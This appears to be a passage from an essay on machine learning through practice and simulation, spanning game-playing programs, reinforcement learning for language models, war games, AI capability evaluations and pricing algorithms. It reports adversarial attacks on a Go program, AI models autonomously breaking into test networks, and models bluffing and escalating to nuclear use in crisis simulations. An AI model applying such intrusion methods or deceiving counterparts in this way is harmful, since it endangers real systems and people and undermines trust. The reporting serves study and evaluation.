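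AlphaZero applied nearly the same method to chess and shogi. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that in chess it overtook Stockfish, a leading conventional program, after four hours of training, and then won 28 and drew 72 of 100 games against it. DeepMind (2018) reported 155 wins and 6 losses in a longer match of 1,000 games. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) credits AlphaZero as the first program to show that a method could be both general and strong. AlphaZero is better evidence for Wiener's claim than Samuel's program was, because nobody had to supply a new list of features for each game, although the researchers did train a separate copy for each.

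AlphaZero still had "perfect knowledge of the game rules". It used them to work out the position after each simulated move, to recognise the end of a game and to score it. A general planning a campaign has no such rules to consult, so a machine doing the same job would have to plan without them.

MuZero, another DeepMind program, learned its own model. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes the three learned functions that make up the model. The first turns an observation, such as the current board, into a set of internal numbers. The second takes those numbers and a possible action, and predicts the next set of numbers and any points gained. The third uses the numbers to estimate which moves are promising and how the game will end. Training only makes the predictions agree with the search's choices,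 the points scored and the eventual results, so the numbers do not have to correspond to pieces on a board.

MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. The same program also learned 57 Atari video games, with a median score about 20 times that of human testers on a scale that sets random play at zero. A machine can therefore reach superhuman play without anyone telling it the rules. But during practice, each game enforced its rules on every move and returned a correct result, and the rules stayed the same for millions of games. MuZero shows that a machine can discover stable rules, but its results don't address Dubarle's objection about changing ones.

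### Cheap repetition

AlphaZero used 5,000 specialised chips to play 44 million games of chess in nine hours of training, or more than 1,300 per second. If each attempt took a day, as testing a change in a shop's prices might, 44 million attempts would take about 120,000 years. A thousand shops taking part at once would reduce this to 120 years, but their customers would change over that time.

MuZero needed 20 billion frames of each Atari game. At the console's 60 frames per second, that is more than ten years of continuous play, though the simulated games took only 12 hours. Schrittwieser's team also tested a version that went back over its old games with the latest network to learn more from them. It used 200 million frames, or about 39 days of play, and its median score was about 7 times the human level. Extra computing can replace much of the experience, but the result was weaker, and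 39 days of uninterrupted trials would still be too many for most activities in which mistakes have serious consequences.

For such activities the machine needs a simulator, a program that imitates the world. Schrittwieser and colleagues observed that planning programs had depended on known rules or an accurate simulator, so people could not apply them directly to robotics, industrial control or intelligent assistants. They presented MuZero, which learns its own model, as a possible solution. The model worked very well in Go, where MuZero gained as much from searching for 10 seconds per move as AlphaZero did with the true rules, although MuZero had trained with searches of about 0.1 seconds. In the Atari games, longer searches helped only a little, and the benefit levelled off at around 100 simulations. The researchers suspected that the model was less accurate in these games.

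Learning a model also requires experience, which was already easy to generate in MuZero's case. An engineer who has neither a simulator nor a large number of past trials has little to learn a model from, and a machine that practises in a poor simulator will learn to exploit the simulator's errors.

### Some success to learn from

Making attempts easy to repeat would not help with the hash, because a machine would learn no more from a billion failures than from one. AlphaGo Zero started by playing random moves against itself, but one side still won each game, so the program had successes to learn from in its first games. A mathematics problem has no equally weak opponent to beat, and a machine that writes random characters will almost never produce the answer.

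Language models get their early successes from human text, which includes many worked solutions. *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the simplest form of training with a verifiable reward. The model writes out its reasoning and marks its final answer, and a program gives a reward of 1 if that answer matches the known one and 0 if it does not.

A widely used form of this training, called GRPO, has the model answer the same question several times and compares the answers with one another. Each answer receives an advantage, which determines how strongly training makes it more or less likely:

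advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

*Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out this calculation. Suppose the model gives eight answers and two are correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. Each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. Training raises the probability of every step in the two correct answers, including any useless remarks, and lowers the probability of the steps in the other six. Over many questions, steps that contribute to correct answers end up more probable.

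| Correct answers out of 8 | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

Training strongly reinforces a rare success. But if all eight answers are wrong, or all eight are right, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. A model with a 1 in 4 chance of solving a problem will have at least one success in about 90 percent of groups of eight. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, more than 99 percent of the groups contain no success, and the computing power used on them is wasted.

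DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in 2025, brought this kind of training to wide attention. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how DeepSeek took a base model, which is trained only to predict text, and used reinforcement learning to find and strengthen effective patterns of reasoning that nobody had programmed. Another textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), says that reinforcement learning became central to reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's o1 and Moonshot AI's Kimi k1.5 partly because automatic checks were available.

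### New abilities or better use of old ones

If a model can learn only from problems it sometimes solves, training may only make its existing abilities reliable. Researchers test this by giving a model many attempts at each problem and counting the problems it solves at least once. According to *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), an influential earlier study found that trained models do better with a single attempt, but that their base models often match or overtake them when given enough attempts.

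An invented example shows how this can happen. A base model solves problem A in 5 percent of attempts and problem B in 1 percent. Training raises the rate for A to 50 percent and reduces the rate for B to zero. With one attempt at each problem, the trained model solves 25 percent of the problems on average and the base model 3 percent. With 256 attempts at each, both models are almost certain to solve A, but the base model also has a 92 percent chance of solving B, which the trained model never solves.

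Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked for the individual word choices behind the improvement from reinforcement learning. On 120 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, reinforcement learning had raised a small model's success rate on a single attempt from 10.0 to 19.3 percent. The researchers had the original model, Qwen3-4B-Base, write the answers, but wherever its choice of next word or word fragment differed from the trained model's, they inserted the trained model's choice. These replacements, at about 4 percent of positions, raised the success rate to 18.4 percent, achieving about nine tenths of the full gain.

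The trained model usually began its answers with "Alright". Making the base model start with this word, with no other help, raised its success rate to 13.2 percent. The base model is unlikely to have learned any mathematics from a single word, so it must already have been able to solve some of the extra problems. But the later insertions contributed more, and simple rules for inserting words such as "Wait" did not reproduce their effect.

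Zhang and colleagues also tested whether training merely makes a model's most likely answers more likely. Power sampling does this without training, by raising the probability of each possible answer to a power and rescaling the results. The researchers used the fourth power, which turns probabilities of 60 and 40 percent into about 84 and 16 percent. On an easier set of problems, this raised the base model's success rate from 71.1 to 73.5 percent, while the trained model reached 84.4 percent. On the AIME problems it gave no consistent improvement. Training therefore does something more specific than making likely answers more likely across the board, at least in models of this size with answers of limited length.

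Other researchers argue that training can create abilities. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) proposes that a model practises small tasks it can already solve, then combines them into chains of reasoning that the base model never produced. This is plausible because gains in accuracy on each step compound. If a problem takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right 60 percent of the time, it solves the whole problem about once in 27,000 attempts. If training on easier problems raises the rate per step to 95 percent, it solves the problem 36 percent of the time. The base model could already do every step, but it had less than a 1 percent chance of solving the whole problem at least once in 256 attempts.

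Part of the dispute is therefore about what counts as a new ability. The practical result matters more for Wiener's claim, and both sides agree that a model in ordinary training of this kind learns nothing from problems on which all its attempts fail. The paper on curriculum reinforcement learning argues that a suitable sequence of training problems can take a model beyond its original limits. The largest models solved famous open problems in mathematics in 2026, so small models at competition level are a poor guide to where those limits lie. But these successes do not show how much of the progress came from reinforcement learning and how much from better base models or longer searches.

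### Self-play for language models

A model trained this way stops learning once it has mastered the available questions with known answers. In Go, the opponent improves along with the player, so practice never becomes too easy. Several research groups have tried to give language models the same advantage.

Absolute Zero, a 2025 system, uses one model both to set problems and to solve them. The problems concern short computer programs, according to *SPADE* (2026), which describes a later system. For a program that doubles a number and adds one, the solver might have to predict the output for the input 3, find an input that gives 7, or reconstruct the program from input-output pairs such as (3, 7) and (5, 11). A computer runs the code to check the answer.

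When the model sets a problem, its reward is 1 minus the solver's average success rate. If the solver succeeds in two attempts out of eight, the reward is 0.75, and if it always succeeds, the reward is zero. This formula alone would give the highest reward to problems that nobody can solve, such as reversing a hash, so a system of this kind also has to withhold the reward when every attempt fails. Absolute Zero generated its own training problems, starting from a single program that returns its input unchanged, but its model had already learned from human text.

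SPIRAL, also from 2025, has language models play zero-sum games. Each round of training has four steps, according to *Stratagem* (2026), which builds on it:

1. The system picks a game.
2. Two copies of the current model play each other.
3. The game's software declares the result and gives each player a reward of +1, 0 or −1.
4. Training adjusts the model, taking account of the role that each copy had, since moving first may be an advantage.

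This restores the feedback AlphaGo Zero had from the start, because every game that is not a draw has a winner, however badly both sides play. The model is meant to learn habits of reasoning that also help outside the games.

Later systems vary the arrangement. *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) uses self-play to produce worked examples of reasoning that can train other models. *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge to the problem-setter and the solver. A judge may extend self-play to tasks that have no automatic check, but if the judge is itself a learning model, the system is correcting itself against itself, as Samuel's did. Absolute Zero and SPIRAL have a fixed check outside the model, which is the computer that runs the code in Absolute Zero and the rules of the games in SPIRAL.

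*SPADE* gives other reasons why self-play is harder in language than in Go. Rewards are sparse, and an open-ended conversation has no board to limit the possible moves. All these systems also need a model that can already read a problem and write a sensible reply.

Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues tried to do without human text even for that first stage in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026). Their system searches among all possible computer programs for ones whose output is useful for a second model to learn to predict. They tested that model on natural data that neither part of the system had seen in training. Its predictions improved steadily as the researchers used more computing power, and during training the system came across recognisable mathematical sequences. The researchers call this a first proof of concept. Predicting data somewhat better is much less than being able to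 answer questions, but the result suggests that human text may be a very efficient source of early success and not the only possible one.

### Superhuman on average

Go meets every condition discussed so far: an exact result, stable rules, games that take few resources to play, and a winner even in the first practice games. KataGo, the strongest Go program whose code is public, learned mainly by self-play and is far stronger than any human under normal conditions. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it 2–1 in July 2026, but he had a two-stone handicap in his favour and five hours to think, while KataGo had to play each move within 20 seconds (观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026)). Commentators had thought he was unlikely to win even one game.

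In 2022, however, a much weaker program beat KataGo in more than 97 percent of games without any handicap. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained it solely to beat KataGo (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022). It played repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo and could consult KataGo's network to predict the replies to its moves. The program plays Go so badly that amateurs can beat it, but it steers KataGo into positions that KataGo misjudges.

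In Go, a player captures a group of connected stones by filling all the empty points next to it. The attacker lets KataGo form a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. Human experts learned to carry out this cyclic attack without a computer's help, and it also worked against other leading Go programs.

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded by starting a small share of the program's practice games from such positions. A KataGo network from May 2023 beat the original attacker in 94 percent of games even without looking ahead, according to the website *Adversarial policies in Go*. But the researchers trained the attacker further, and it won 47 percent of games against the same network playing at a superhuman setting.

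In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three kinds of defence. The first was Wu's, in two later versions of KataGo. For the second, they ran nine rounds in which the attacker and the defender took turns to train against each other. For the third, they replaced KataGo's type of neural network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a transformer, the type behind language models. They measured how much the defender searched by the number of positions it visited before each move. KataGo is already superhuman at 64 positions per move.

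| Defence | New attack | Visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice from cyclic positions, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| Practice from cyclic positions, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Transformer network | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

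The defences did make attacks harder. The newly trained attacker in the fourth row won only 4 percent of games when the defender searched 4,096 positions per move. But training it took less than 5 percent of the computing power used to train the defender. *ResTNet* (2024) reports that a network combining the two designs significantly reduced the cyclic attack's success rate from about 70 percent. Tseng's team notes that such a hybrid remained vulnerable to some cyclic positions.

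The gift attack in the first row exploits a rule against repeating an earlier position. KataGo gives up two stones as if it could capture one back, but the rule forbids the recapture. The rule was part of the program's input. In a discussion of *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research, KataGo's developer explained that the rule makes no difference in more than 99.9 percent of positions. When he changed the rule, the network's predictions in the critical positions stayed the same. Similarly, rings of stones are rare when KataGo plays itself, so it gets too little training on them, and what it has learned about ordinary fights between large groups does not carry over well enough.

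A self-taught machine is therefore reliable mainly in the situations that its own style of play produces. Its score is an average over those situations, so always losing from a position it almost never reaches may hardly lower the score. An opponent trying to win will look for that position. The minimax theorem implies that some strategy holds up against every opponent, but self-play did not find one for Go. Tseng and colleagues suggest methods that train against a varied population of opponents or aim directly at an equilibrium, which have worked in poker and the board game Stratego.

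All the attackers trained against a copy of KataGo that had stopped learning, so it had the weakness Wiener saw in machines with fixed weights. Tseng's team proposes several remedies, including a defender that keeps learning while its opponents search for an exploit, which is close to what Wiener wanted from a learning machine.

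## War and learning from simulated conflict

Nobody can practise nuclear war by fighting it repeatedly, the way a Go program can keep playing games. Wiener argued in 1960 that even if humanity survived a few nuclear wars, weapons were changing so fast that the lessons of those wars would soon be out of date. A learning machine would therefore need a war game, a simulated conflict between people or machines in which fixed rules or an umpire determine the results.

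In *God and Golem, Inc.*, Wiener doubted that such a game could be accurate. Armies had long played war games, but the rules had always lagged behind actual warfare. When wars were frequent and weapons changed slowly, veterans at least knew what fighting was like. But no one had fought in a war between two atomic powers, so people could only guess at the hunger, disease and demoralisation that would follow.

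He also suspected that the guesses would be biased. If nuclear war destroyed both sides, armies, navies and missile companies would lose much of their purpose, while anyone who predicted mild after-effects could pose as a patriot. A machine that learned from a game built on such predictions could not detect errors in them.

### Fixed rules and umpires

In a rule-scored war game, a rule book determines the result of each move. In a free-form game, players may try almost anything, and umpires decide what happens. In *Political Gaming*, a paper for the US Army War College, the political scientist Lincoln Bloomfield (1959) described rule-scored games as a product of the nineteenth century and free-form games as more recent.

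In the mid-1950s, two rival divisions at RAND each built a game about the Cold War. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* reconstructs both from RAND's archives. In the mathematicians' game, which lasted two weeks, the players jointly managed 19 countries, each with a simple economy of five commodities. Olaf Helmer, who helped design it, wanted political experts to use their judgement when setting up the model, but not during play. He thought a player acted as "something like an analogue computer", turning information into decisions.

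The rules specified the damage from a hydrogen bomb. At the first level, an attack destroyed 50 percent of the target's capital and 30 percent of its population. This level applied if nobody had hit the attacker earlier that year or the target the year before. Otherwise the losses were 30 and 15 percent. A third level of attack always destroyed 60 percent of capital and 40 percent of population. If a country suffered several attacks in a year, only the largest losses counted.

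At the first two levels, therefore, a country that struck first did up to twice as much damage as one that struck back. A country that had already suffered the heaviest losses could also retaliate without losing anything more that year. The United States and the Soviet Union opened one round by bombing each other, and the Middle East player then occupied both. The final round also ended in atomic war.

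The social scientists considered this game ridiculous. Herbert Goldhamer, Hans Speier and their colleagues played their own version four times between February 1955 and April 1956, and nobody used a nuclear weapon. Teams representing governments gave their moves to referees, who could reject an implausible move or leak part of a secret one. A group called Nature introduced events that no government controls, such as famines, inventions and the deaths of important people.

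According to Bloomfield, RAND's experimenters soon gave up assigning numerical values to political and economic factors, concluding that formal payoffs would oversimplify the world and confuse any assessment of the strategies. The organisers of a war game can name a winner by counting territory, damage and casualties, but Bloomfield called victory in a political game "not a very meaningful concept". In *Some Observations on Political Gaming*, Goldhamer and Speier (1959) recommended political games for education, for finding research problems and for testing a strategy before it is tried in the real world.

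*Moral Choices Without Moral Language* attributes the restraint in the social scientists' game to its realism, which made players feel responsible for what they did. One participant recalled that people who had called for bold policies in print became as cautious as the leaders they had criticised. This explanation is plausible, but the two games also differed in their players, secrecy and referees, and the table of losses in the mathematicians' game gave players a reason to strike first. Reid Pauly's study of 26 later games, played from 1958 to 1972, provides better evidence. Players used nuclear weapons in only two of them, and the many diplomats, officers and nuclear strategists who took part were more reluctant to do so than other players.

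Neither kind of game is well suited to training a machine. Robert Specht, a RAND mathematician, saw that realistic games soon became too complicated to repeat and that games that were easy to repeat were too simple to be realistic. The social scientists' fourth round occupied 13 people almost full-time for a month, so a thousand such rounds in succession would take 83 years. The umpires' verdicts were also only opinions about what would have happened. A computer can play a thousand rounds of a rule-scored game quickly, but it learns whatever consequences the designers wrote into the rules.

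RAND researchers Shubik and Brewer (1971) were still looking for a compromise between free-form and rigid games. In *Methodological Advances in Political Gaming*, they reported complaints that free-form games were unscientific because nobody could replicate them, and that rigid games kept players from exploring possibilities the designers had left out. They proposed a game for one person and a computer, with partly fixed rules.

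In 1962, players of another RAND game, SAFE, planned American and Soviet forces for the next ten years over six rounds. Brown and Paxson (1975), in *A Retrospective Look at Some Strategy and Force Evaluation Games*, made a rare comparison of such plans with the forces the two countries actually built. The main reasons for the differences included unforeseen changes in policy and technology. The organisers had meant the game as orientation, not as a forecast, but a machine trained on it would have prepared for conditions that did not occur.

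Bloomfield thought that using games to predict the future was the "ultimate temerity", partly because Americans playing foreign leaders might not react as those leaders would. RAND had tried to reduce this problem. Goldhamer and Speier note that all their players had lived for a time in the country whose government they represented and knew many members of its ruling groups.

### Dogfights

A gun duel between two fighter aircraft is much easier to simulate than a cold war. In August 2020 the American defence research agency DARPA held the AlphaDogfight Trials, a tournament for programs that flew simulated F-16s. The winning program, from the small company Heron Systems, then beat an experienced Air Force F-16 pilot 5–0.

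Heron had trained the program by reinforcement learning, and the simulator provided almost everything this method needs. It calculated how each aircraft would respond to the controls. The only weapon was the gun, which did damage while the opponent was within range and inside a narrow cone ahead of the attacker's nose. Each duel was short and had a definite result.

The simulator also gave the program the opponent's exact position and motion, whereas a pilot in a real fight has to keep the other aircraft in sight and judge its speed and direction by eye. The program often flew straight at its opponent and fired at close range, which American pilots are not allowed to do in training because of the risk of a collision. A program trained only in a simulator has no reason to avoid that risk unless its score includes a penalty for it.

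DARPA and the Air Force then moved from the simulator to the X-62A, a modified F-16. Programs trained by machine learning first flew it in December 2022. Over 21 flights the engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of software, so even with a good simulator, the real aircraft required a lot of work. In September 2023 the X-62A fought practice duels against an F-16 with a human pilot, coming within about 2,000 feet of it. Safety pilots on board never had to take over. DARPA's April 2024 announcement gave no score, so the flights are evidence that such a program can fly safely at close quarters, but not that it would win.

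Combat at longer range is harder to simulate. In 2025 the Swedish manufacturer Saab and the German company Helsing flew a Gripen E fighter with a program that manoeuvred it against opponents beyond visual range and told the pilot when to fire. At that distance each side observes the other mainly through sensors, so a simulator must imitate radar, jamming and deception by an enemy who keeps the details of its equipment secret. Unlike the laws of flight, which are fixed and the same for both sides, an enemy's radar and tactics can change during a war.

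### Breaking into a network

Testers can also check the result of an attack on a computer network, because the attacker either gains control of the target or fails. A practice network can run the same kinds of software as a real one, so it can be more realistic than a flight simulator.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds practice networks of this kind, called cyber ranges. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that two OpenAI models have solved the hardest of these without human help.

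This range, called Zero Energy, has stronger security controls, and its designers had not deliberately left a way in, so the models had to find their own. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

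Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. It also reports that the task was easier because AISI had switched off the model's safeguards against misuse, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The result therefore does not show that someone using the public version could break into a real company's network.

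The missing security team matters most for the comparison with war. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published before the Zero Energy test, says its ranges lacked active defenders, defensive tools and penalties for setting off alerts. Practising under those conditions would not reward a machine for stealth. Real defenders can cut off an intruder, change passwords or plant false information. AISI could add a second machine as the defender, which would make the exercise a contest like Go. However, the attacks on KataGo suggest that a defender trained this way might still lose to a method it had never encountered.

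Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre wants organisations to reassess their resilience now, without waiting for a more realistic test.

### Language models in nuclear crises

Language models have made it easy to play games that once needed a roomful of officials. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had each of five models play all eight countries in a simulated world, and found that the models tended to escalate conflicts. Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. According to Kenneth Payne's summary of the study in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and their decisions depended heavily on how the scenario was framed.

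Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, thought most such tests were too simple because many involved a single decision and left no time for reputations to develop. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers. Each model played each of the others six times and itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On each turn, a model assessed the situation and forecast its opponent's next action. It then announced an intended action and chose an actual one, which could differ from the one it had announced. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored each option by its level of violence but showed the models only verbal descriptions. Occasionally the simulation replaced an action with a more violent one, and only the side that had chosen the action was told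 it was an accident.

The table shows how many times each model reached each of four levels of nuclear escalation, with counts converted from Payne's percentages. Each model has 14 chances to reach each level, because a game against itself counts twice.

| | Nuclear signalling | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic attack | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14 | 12 | 9 | 0 |
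| Gemini 3 Flash | 14 | 11 | 4 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 13 | 9 | 5 | 2 |

Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war. GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in another, and the accident rule turned both into all-out war.

GPT-5.2 escalated further and won more often when a game had a deadline. It lost all four of its open-ended games against the other models but won six of eight with a deadline. Its median peak escalation per game rose from 175 to 900 on a scale that ends at 1,000. One explanation from game theory is that a player who knows which turn is the last has less reason to fear retaliation. But the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, and Payne acknowledges that he could not fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario.

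The models also used their reputations. Claude's actions matched its announcements 84 percent of the time when the stakes were low, but it usually went further than announced once a conflict became nuclear. GPT-5.2 often did less than it announced. On the final turn of one game, Gemini used this pattern to predict a conventional attack, but GPT-5.2 struck with nuclear weapons. Schelling emphasised that threats work only if the other side believes them, and in this game GPT-5.2's habit of bluffing made its real attack harder to foresee.

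Eight of the 30 options were concessions, ranging from a minimal gesture to surrender, and no model chose any of them in roughly 650 decisions. Payne suggests that training may make escalation easier to learn than giving in, or that the models treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation. The scoring may also be part of the reason, because it did not count a settlement as a success for both sides. Every game had a winner, including those that ended in all-out nuclear war, so the rules could reward what Wiener called a nominal victory on points.

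These results are not reliable forecasts of what governments would do. The sample is only 21 games, and Gemini's 7 percent rate of all-out war amounts to one game. Payne also chose each country's strengths and its leader's personality, and he made one leader tolerant of risk. Players in Pauly's sample used nuclear weapons in 2 of 26 games, far less often than Payne's models did, but they faced different scenarios and had umpires. Payne argues that AI simulations are useful for studying strategy only if researchers calibrate them against what is known about human reasoning.

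The results are more useful as evidence about the models. Payne writes that defence ministries and intelligence agencies are already exploring how AI might support decisions in a crisis. An official who consults a model needs to know whether it ever recommends backing down, even if no real leader would behave as the model does. But OpenAI has since released newer models, and the differences between the three models Payne tested suggest that each new one needs its own test.

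The models in these experiments did not learn war in the way Wiener imagined, either. Payne's models could adapt to an opponent during a game, but he did not retrain them on the results.

### Tasks a machine can practise

Military tasks differ in whether anyone can check the result and in how well a simulator can stand in for the real thing.

| Task | Can anyone check the result? | Can a simulator stand in for it? |
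|---|---|---|
| Winning a gun duel in the air | Yes, within minutes | Largely, if it also imitates what each side can see |
| Breaking into a network | Yes, within hours | Largely, if it includes active defenders |
| Defending a network | Partly, since a quiet network may hide an intruder | Partly, because real attackers may use new methods |
| Planning forces for the next ten years | Only years later, and only in part | Poorly, because policy and technology change |
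| Managing a nuclear crisis | People can see whether war breaks out, but not which decision prevented it | Nobody can compare it with a war between two nuclear powers |

The first two tasks come closest to what Wiener's machine needs. A campaign contains many tasks like these, and commanders can measure some of their results in the field. General Kenney, for example, could count days of bombing in the Bismarck Sea. Succeeding at more of these tasks does not guarantee a better outcome to the war, because somebody still has to decide which targets are worth attacking and when to stop.

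Deterrence is the hardest case because success means that no attack happens. If a government threatens retaliation and its enemy does not attack, the threat may have worked, or the enemy may never have intended to attack. More years of peace do not show which explanation is right, since nobody can replay them without the threat. A simulator could replay them, but the result would depend on what its designers believed about the enemy.

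In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement does not prevent a government from asking a machine for advice. If the machine learned from a war game, its advice will depend on the game's assumptions, and a leader with minutes to decide will have little time to examine them.

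## Business, from management games to automated trade

A company can measure its results from its accounts at the end of the year, but a government cannot measure the results of a year of deterrence. A bad year in business also rarely kills anyone. Business should therefore be one of the easiest functions for Wiener's machine to take over, and a market with a few sellers should be one of the easiest conflicts to write as a game.

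### Firms on paper

The first widely used management game grew out of war-gaming. In 1956 a group from the American Management Association visited the Naval War College, where officers practised decisions in simulated battles, and asked why executives should not practise the same way. The association's game ran on an IBM 650 computer from 1957. Up to five teams each ran a company with one product. Every quarter a team set its price, its output and its spending on marketing, research and plant, and the computer calculated each team's sales. A session covered five to ten simulated years.

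The Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh soon had a more elaborate game, modelled on the market for packaged detergents. Three teams competed, each move represented a month, and each team made about 300 decisions per move.

The extra detail brought the game closer to a manager's work, but both games still calculated sales from the teams' decisions with a formula the designers had written. A team in the association's game could not buy a rival, sue it or move into another trade. As with a rule-scored war game, a machine that practised on either game would have learned only what the designers had put into it. The designers wanted to train managers, and a game can do that without being accurate enough to train a machine.

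Herbert Simon, who taught at Carnegie, predicted in *The Corporation: Will It Be Managed by Machines?* (1960) that in much less than twenty-five years machines would be technically able to replace people in every function of an organisation. He expected costs to decide how work was divided, with people keeping the work in which their relative advantage was greatest. Computers did take over much of what he called programmed decisions, such as when to reorder stock. But by 1985 no machine could do a general manager's job at any price, so his technical forecast was wrong.

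Mikhail Botvinnik, a world chess champion and electrical engineer, tried to apply chess methods to Soviet planning. His program Pioneer considered only moves that served a definite aim, such as attacking a particular piece, instead of searching every line. It never became a strong player, but Botvinnik and his colleagues adapted the approach to scheduling repairs at power stations, a problem with a fixed list of equipment and a cost for every schedule. He also hoped to apply it to the whole economy, but planners would first have had to agree on what to maximise.

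### Auctions with written rules

Game theorists had their greatest practical success in auctions, where the seller writes the rules and can enforce them. Suppose two firms submit sealed bids for a radio licence, and the higher bidder wins and pays its own bid. Each firm knows what the licence is worth to itself, but knows only that its rival's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 million dollars. In equilibrium, each firm bids half its value. A firm that values the licence at 80 million therefore bids 40 million, and its rival's bid is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 50 million.

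| Bid (millions) | Chance of winning | Gain from winning | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 60% | 50 | 30 |
| 40 | 80% | 40 | 32 |
| 50 | 100% | 30 | 30 |

A higher bid wins more often but leaves less profit, and expected profit is highest at a bid of 40 million dollars. If the winner instead pays the loser's bid, each firm should bid its full value, because its bid affects whether it wins but not what it pays. On these assumptions, both kinds of auction raise about 33 million dollars on average.

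An auction's results depend on whether its assumptions hold. New Zealand sold radio licences in 1990 by charging each winner the second-highest bid, without setting a minimum price. The economist John McMillan reports in *Selling Spectrum Rights* (1994) that one firm bid NZ$100,000 and paid NZ$6, the only other bid. The rule worked as the theory predicts, but it could not produce a high price without a second serious bidder.

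The United States held its first spectrum auction in July 1994, using a design by the economists Paul Milgrom, Robert Wilson and Preston McAfee. All the licences were on sale at once, over many rounds, and bidding stayed open on every licence until nobody raised a bid on any of them. A firm that needed several licences could therefore change its plans as prices rose. The first ten licences raised $617 million.

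Bidders still had to estimate what a licence would earn, which depended on events outside the auction. NextWave won licences in 1996 with bids of about $4.7 billion and was bankrupt two years later.

Bidders could also use the rules in ways the designers had not intended. In Germany's 1999 spectrum auction, each new bid for a block had to exceed the last by at least 10 percent. According to *What Really Matters in Auction Design* (2002) by the economist Paul Klemperer, Mannesmann opened with 18.18 million marks per megahertz on five blocks and 20 million on the other five. Raising 18.18 by 10 percent gives about 20. Its rival T-Mobile took the bids as an offer to split the blocks evenly at 20 million and accepted it, and the auction closed after two rounds.

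Software now does much of the world's bidding and trading. When somebody opens a web page, programs may bid for its ad space before the page finishes loading. An advertiser can get thousands of results a day this way, so the conditions are close to those in which game-playing machines learn well.

Financial trading also produces a profit or loss within seconds, but past prices are a poor simulator because they do not react to the trader's own orders. Trading rules can also pass tests on past prices by luck. If a researcher tests 1,000 worthless rules and each has a 5 percent chance of passing, about 50 will look profitable. Software errors can be expensive too. In August 2012, faulty software at the American broker Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders in 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $400 million.

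### Programs that learn not to undercut

Pricing programs also get frequent feedback. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had two of them learn by trial and error in a simulated market. The programs sold similar products, chose among 15 prices and stored only the last pair of prices. They could not communicate, and they were given no model of demand and no instruction to cooperate.

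Each program used Q-learning, a simple kind of reinforcement learning. It kept a table with an entry for every price it might charge after every possible pair of previous prices, which makes 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 entries. An entry estimates the total future profit from charging that price, with later profits counting for less. After each period the program corrected one entry:

new entry = (1 − α) × old entry + α × (profit + δ × best entry for the next situation)

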